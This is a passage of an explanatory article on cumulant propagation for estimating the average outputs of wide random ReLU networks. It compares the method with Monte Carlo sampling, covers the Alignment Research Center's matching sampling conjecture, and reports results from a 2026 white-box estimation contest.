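A layer resembles a time step, because its outputs depend only on those of the layer before. As in a conventional weather model, all the uncertainty comes from the starting state. But each layer has its own weights, whereas a Markov chain usually applies the same matrix at every step. The shortcuts for long horizons, such as stopping at a steady state or squaring the matrix, therefore don't apply. A grid is also infeasible, as it was for the weather.

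A Monte Carlo run puts one random input through the network. Each run takes about n² multiplications per layer, and its output has a variance of around 1, so reaching a typical error of e takes about 1/e² runs. For a fixed depth, the total is on the order of n²/e² multiplications.

### Cumulants

Wu and colleagues describe the distribution at each layer by its cumulants. For a single random quantity X, these are the numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on in the series

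ln E[exp(sX)] = κ₁s + κ₂s²/2! + κ₃s³/3! + κ₄s⁴/4! + …

The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth compares its tails with those of a Gaussian (normal) distribution. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the logarithm of E[exp(sX)] is μs + σ²s²/2. This has no terms beyond s², so every cumulant above the second is zero. The higher cumulants therefore measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. Setting them all to zero is a closure assumption, like the one that failed for the splitting bell curve in the weather section.

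It works better here because a wide layer adds up many small contributions. The cumulants of independent quantities add, and multiplying a quantity by w multiplies its k-th cumulant by wᵏ. Suppose a unit adds up 256 independent quantities with the same distribution, each with a weight of 1/16. The sum has the same variance as one of them, since 256/16² = 1. Its third cumulant is 1/16 as large, and its fourth is 1/256 as large.

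A set of quantities also has joint cumulants. The second-order ones are the covariances, and the third-order ones describe how three units vary together. For a width of n, the table of order k has nᵏ entries. A width of 256 gives 65,536 covariances, 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones.

### One ReLU unit, then many

Let Z be a standard normal input and R = max(Z, 0) the output of a ReLU unit. Negative inputs contribute nothing to the average, so

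E[R] = ∫₀^∞ z × exp(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

The average of R² is half that of Z², or 0.5, because the distribution of Z is symmetric. The variance of R is therefore 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. R is zero half the time and follows half a bell curve otherwise, so it is far from Gaussian, with a third cumulant of 0.326.

Suppose a unit in the next layer receives R₁ − R₂, the difference between two such independent outputs. Its input has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If we treat that input as Gaussian, we estimate the mean after the next ReLU as 0.399 × √0.682 = 0.3294. The true value is 0.2821, so the estimate is 17% too high. If the unit instead receives 256 independent outputs, half with weight 1/√128 and half with weight −1/√128, the variance and the Gaussian estimate stay the same, but the true value rises to 0.3293. The error falls to about 0.04% because the fourth cumulant is 128 times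 smaller.

### Passing cumulants through the network

Wu and colleagues' method is a form of cumulant propagation, which the Alignment Research Center introduced in 2022. The version that keeps only means and covariances has five steps:

1. Start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every input, and a covariance of 0 for every pair.
2. For the weighted sums, multiply the list of means by the weight matrix W, and replace the covariance matrix Σ with WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. This step adds no error.
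3. For the ReLU, treat each unit's input as Gaussian and calculate the mean and variance of its output, as in the example above.
4. Multiply the covariance of each pair of units by the two probabilities that their inputs are positive.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each layer, then apply step 2 once more to get the average output.

Step 4 keeps only the first term of an infinite series. For two ReLU units whose standard normal inputs have correlation ρ, the covariance of the outputs is

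ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + …

In the first layer of a network with width 256, a typical correlation is about 1/16. The first term then gives a covariance of 0.0156, and the exact value is 0.0159. The approximation improves as the network gets wider, because the correlations shrink. But a unit's correlation with itself is always 1, so the first term gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341 at any width. Step 3 therefore calculates the variances separately.

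More accurate versions also track third-order or fourth-order cumulants and use them to correct the Gaussian calculation at each activation. They take similar care with cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once. When Wu and colleagues removed this treatment of repeated units and a related feature, the error stopped falling as the width grew, and the method no longer matched sampling.

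### What the theory guarantees

Let K be the highest order of cumulants that the program tracks. The mean squared error is then of order 1/nᴷ. Passing a table with nᴷ entries through a layer takes work of order nᴷ⁺¹. From K = 3 on, the program can store the largest table as a combination of smaller ones, which saves another factor of n without changing the answer. Leaving out constant factors, the work compares as follows:

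| Highest order K | Mean squared error | Sampling | Cumulants, full table | Cumulants, factorized table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/n² | n⁴ | n³ | – |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n³ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁶ | n⁵ | n⁴ |

If the permitted error lies between two rows, the program has to use the next higher order, which loses part of the advantage over sampling. Wu and colleagues therefore prove a bound of order n/e², compared with n²/e² for sampling. Their bound holds for every permitted error e where e² is at most of order 1/n² and at least some fixed power of 1/n. For larger permitted errors, the theorem guarantees only that the method matches sampling.

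The proof also assumes a fixed depth and a polynomial activation. The ReLU is not a polynomial, so the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments. The bound covers the average over random networks, so unlike the leak in finite state projection, it doesn't limit the error in any particular case. The user also can't estimate the error by repeating the calculation, because it gives the same number every time.

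### Tests at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks of various widths and depths, using five sets of random weights for each. They sampled each network 17 billion times to get nearly exact averages, so that they could measure the errors.

In networks with four hidden layers of width 256, cumulant propagation beat Monte Carlo across seven orders of magnitude of compute. In some cases it reached the same mean squared error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the factorized versions beat Monte Carlo by a factor of about 1,000. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

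The approximate calculation also had a large advantage over sampling for small probabilities. In this test, the last activation gave 1 if its input was above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability that the input exceeded 3. A third-order calculation took about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sampling runs. Its relative error was below 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, which is 100 times smaller than one in 5,695. By the required-runs formula, plain sampling would need about 6 million runs for that accuracy.

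Plain sampling is worse than answering "zero" at such probabilities. The squared error of answering zero is p², while the average squared error of an estimate from N runs is about p/N, which is larger whenever p is below 1/N. A fairer comparison used the runs to estimate the mean, variance and third cumulant of the last input and calculated the tail from those. This was much more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than cumulant propagation. At small enough probabilities, no method in the test was much better than answering zero. The study didn't include importance sampling or splitting, the methods that helped with rare events in the gene models, so it doesn't show how cumulant propagation compares with the best simulation methods.

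### Depth, clock time and training

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the programs often took longer to run than sampling, even when they did less arithmetic. Wu and colleagues explain that a small share of the operations, written in slow Python code, took most of the time. They expect better programming to fix this but haven't shown that it does.

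Depth is a more basic limit. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of one run, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree. With third-order cumulants (K = 3), doubling the depth therefore multiplies the error by about eight, while sampling's error stays the same. The computation needed for the factorized version also grows with the square of the depth. At width 256 with eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version was already worse than sampling. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can even increase the error.

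The method also depends on the weights being random. Training adjusts the weights together to produce a particular behavior, so some high-order cumulants may become too important to leave out. The study reports no accuracy results for trained networks, but in a small training experiment, a network of width 8 was trained to imitate a random one of width 16. Using cumulants to estimate the training error worked, but slightly less efficiently than using the usual random samples. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because random errors partly cancel out over many training steps, while the errors of cumulant propagation are systematic.

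### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center hopes to extend the approach to trained networks, because an AI system might behave dangerously only in situations too rare to turn up in testing. Its research rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, which the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out in detail. For any type of network, the conjecture holds that there is an estimator, a program that takes the weights and a short explanation of the network's structure. For every choice of weights, some explanation no longer than a constant times the list of weights should allow the estimator to meet three conditions:

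- it takes no more time than 1/e² runs of the network, up to a constant factor;
- its mean squared error is at most e² times the variance of one run, the same as for sampling;
- it is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the structure instead of assuming that the inputs it has tried are typical.

The main argument is that a large deviation from a simple prediction must have a cause. For example, suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and a circuit outputs 1 when two conditions hold, that x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and that x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Treating the conditions as independent gives a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The true probability is 1/8 because both conditions require x₂ to be 1, and an explanation can include this fact.

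Some deviations are accidents. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but only ten of them matter, and it outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish this from 50%. Given which ten bits matter, an estimator can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. If there is time for only 512 runs, it can check half the combinations, but its error is then not much smaller than sampling's. The principle therefore states only that an estimator can match sampling in general.

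More structure can make the gain much larger. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. About three million runs give a rough estimate of the three separate probabilities, but seeing the failure once would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

The Alignment Research Center points out that in the simplest version of the principle, the explanation could just state the answer. The current version therefore adds a second input, the context, and requires accuracy on average over random contexts, so one stored number is no longer enough. The Center also notes that an explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so a stronger version requires a program that builds the explanation during training, in about the time training takes.

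The estimator doesn't have to be able to check the explanation, so a wrong explanation could produce a wrong estimate without any warning. If developers try many networks and keep one whose average output is unusual by chance, the explanation can only include that fact without proof. Requiring proof would mean multiplying the permitted time by the number of weights, which the Alignment Research Center considers impractical.

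"Mechanistic" also has no formal definition, so nobody can yet prove or refute the full conjecture. The requirement is strict. For example, if a network outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs but the explanation predicts an average of 0, the estimator should count only those hundred inputs and give an estimate of 100/2ⁿ, where n here is the number of input bits, while sampling would give 1. If the network does always output 1, the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong until someone supplies a better explanation.

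Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold because it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. The solved cases are much simpler and include random networks, the chance that a random input satisfies a random logical formula, and the permanents of random matrices with entries of 1 and −1. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center reported partial progress on trained networks with a single very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained.

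### A public contest

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center and AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning contests, invited the public to find better methods. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that contestants may use any method, including sampling, although the organizers expect the best possible ones to avoid it. Each entry estimates the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a fixed budget of arithmetic, enough for about 65,000 plain runs per network. The organizers changed the size of the networks twice:

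| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Depth divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

If the conjectured error formula is right, cumulant propagation should do worst in Phase 1 and best in Phase 2, where the ratio is the same as in the tests with four hidden layers. The results so far fit this prediction. In the warm-up round, the leading entries appeared to combine third-order cumulants with trained networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling.

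*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, cites measurements in which the gain from the organizers' third-order cumulant method fell from a factor of 46 at a depth of 4 to 1.3 at a depth of 32, where the method was also unstable. Several contestants improved sampling by replacing random inputs with about 66,000 fixed directions, spread evenly by a mathematical construction. An update of the survey, jamesrahenry's *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), reports that a group called Team Puffi reduced the third-order method's error by 77% at layer 32, but the result was still about eight times worse than sampling with the fixed directions. The group did better by using cumulants to correct a sampled answer. It compared the sampled averages at layer 9 with a cumulant estimate and adjusted the final averages accordingly, which lowered their mean squared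 error by 17.6%.

In Phase 2, cumulant methods regained their advantage over sampling. The published third-order algorithm would have needed almost four times the budget, but 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, describes a version that needs a quarter of the budget. It compresses the contributions of earlier layers and approximates part of the fourth-order cumulants with a single number per layer. The contest score multiplies the mean squared error by the share of the budget used, counting any share below 10% as 10%. 504aldo's entry scored about 200 times better than pure sampling but ranked tenth of 139 on September 10. Submissions closed on October 17, and the final ranking uses new networks.

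Another Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), averages a modified covariance propagation with sampling, using weights of 0.75 and 0.25. This can help because the two methods make unrelated errors. If their mean squared errors are E and 3E respectively, the blend has an error of 0.75² × E + 0.25² × 3E = 0.75E, which is 25% less than that of the modified covariance propagation alone. The entry reports an improvement of 24.85% over its baseline, though its score was more than 50 times worse than 504aldo's.
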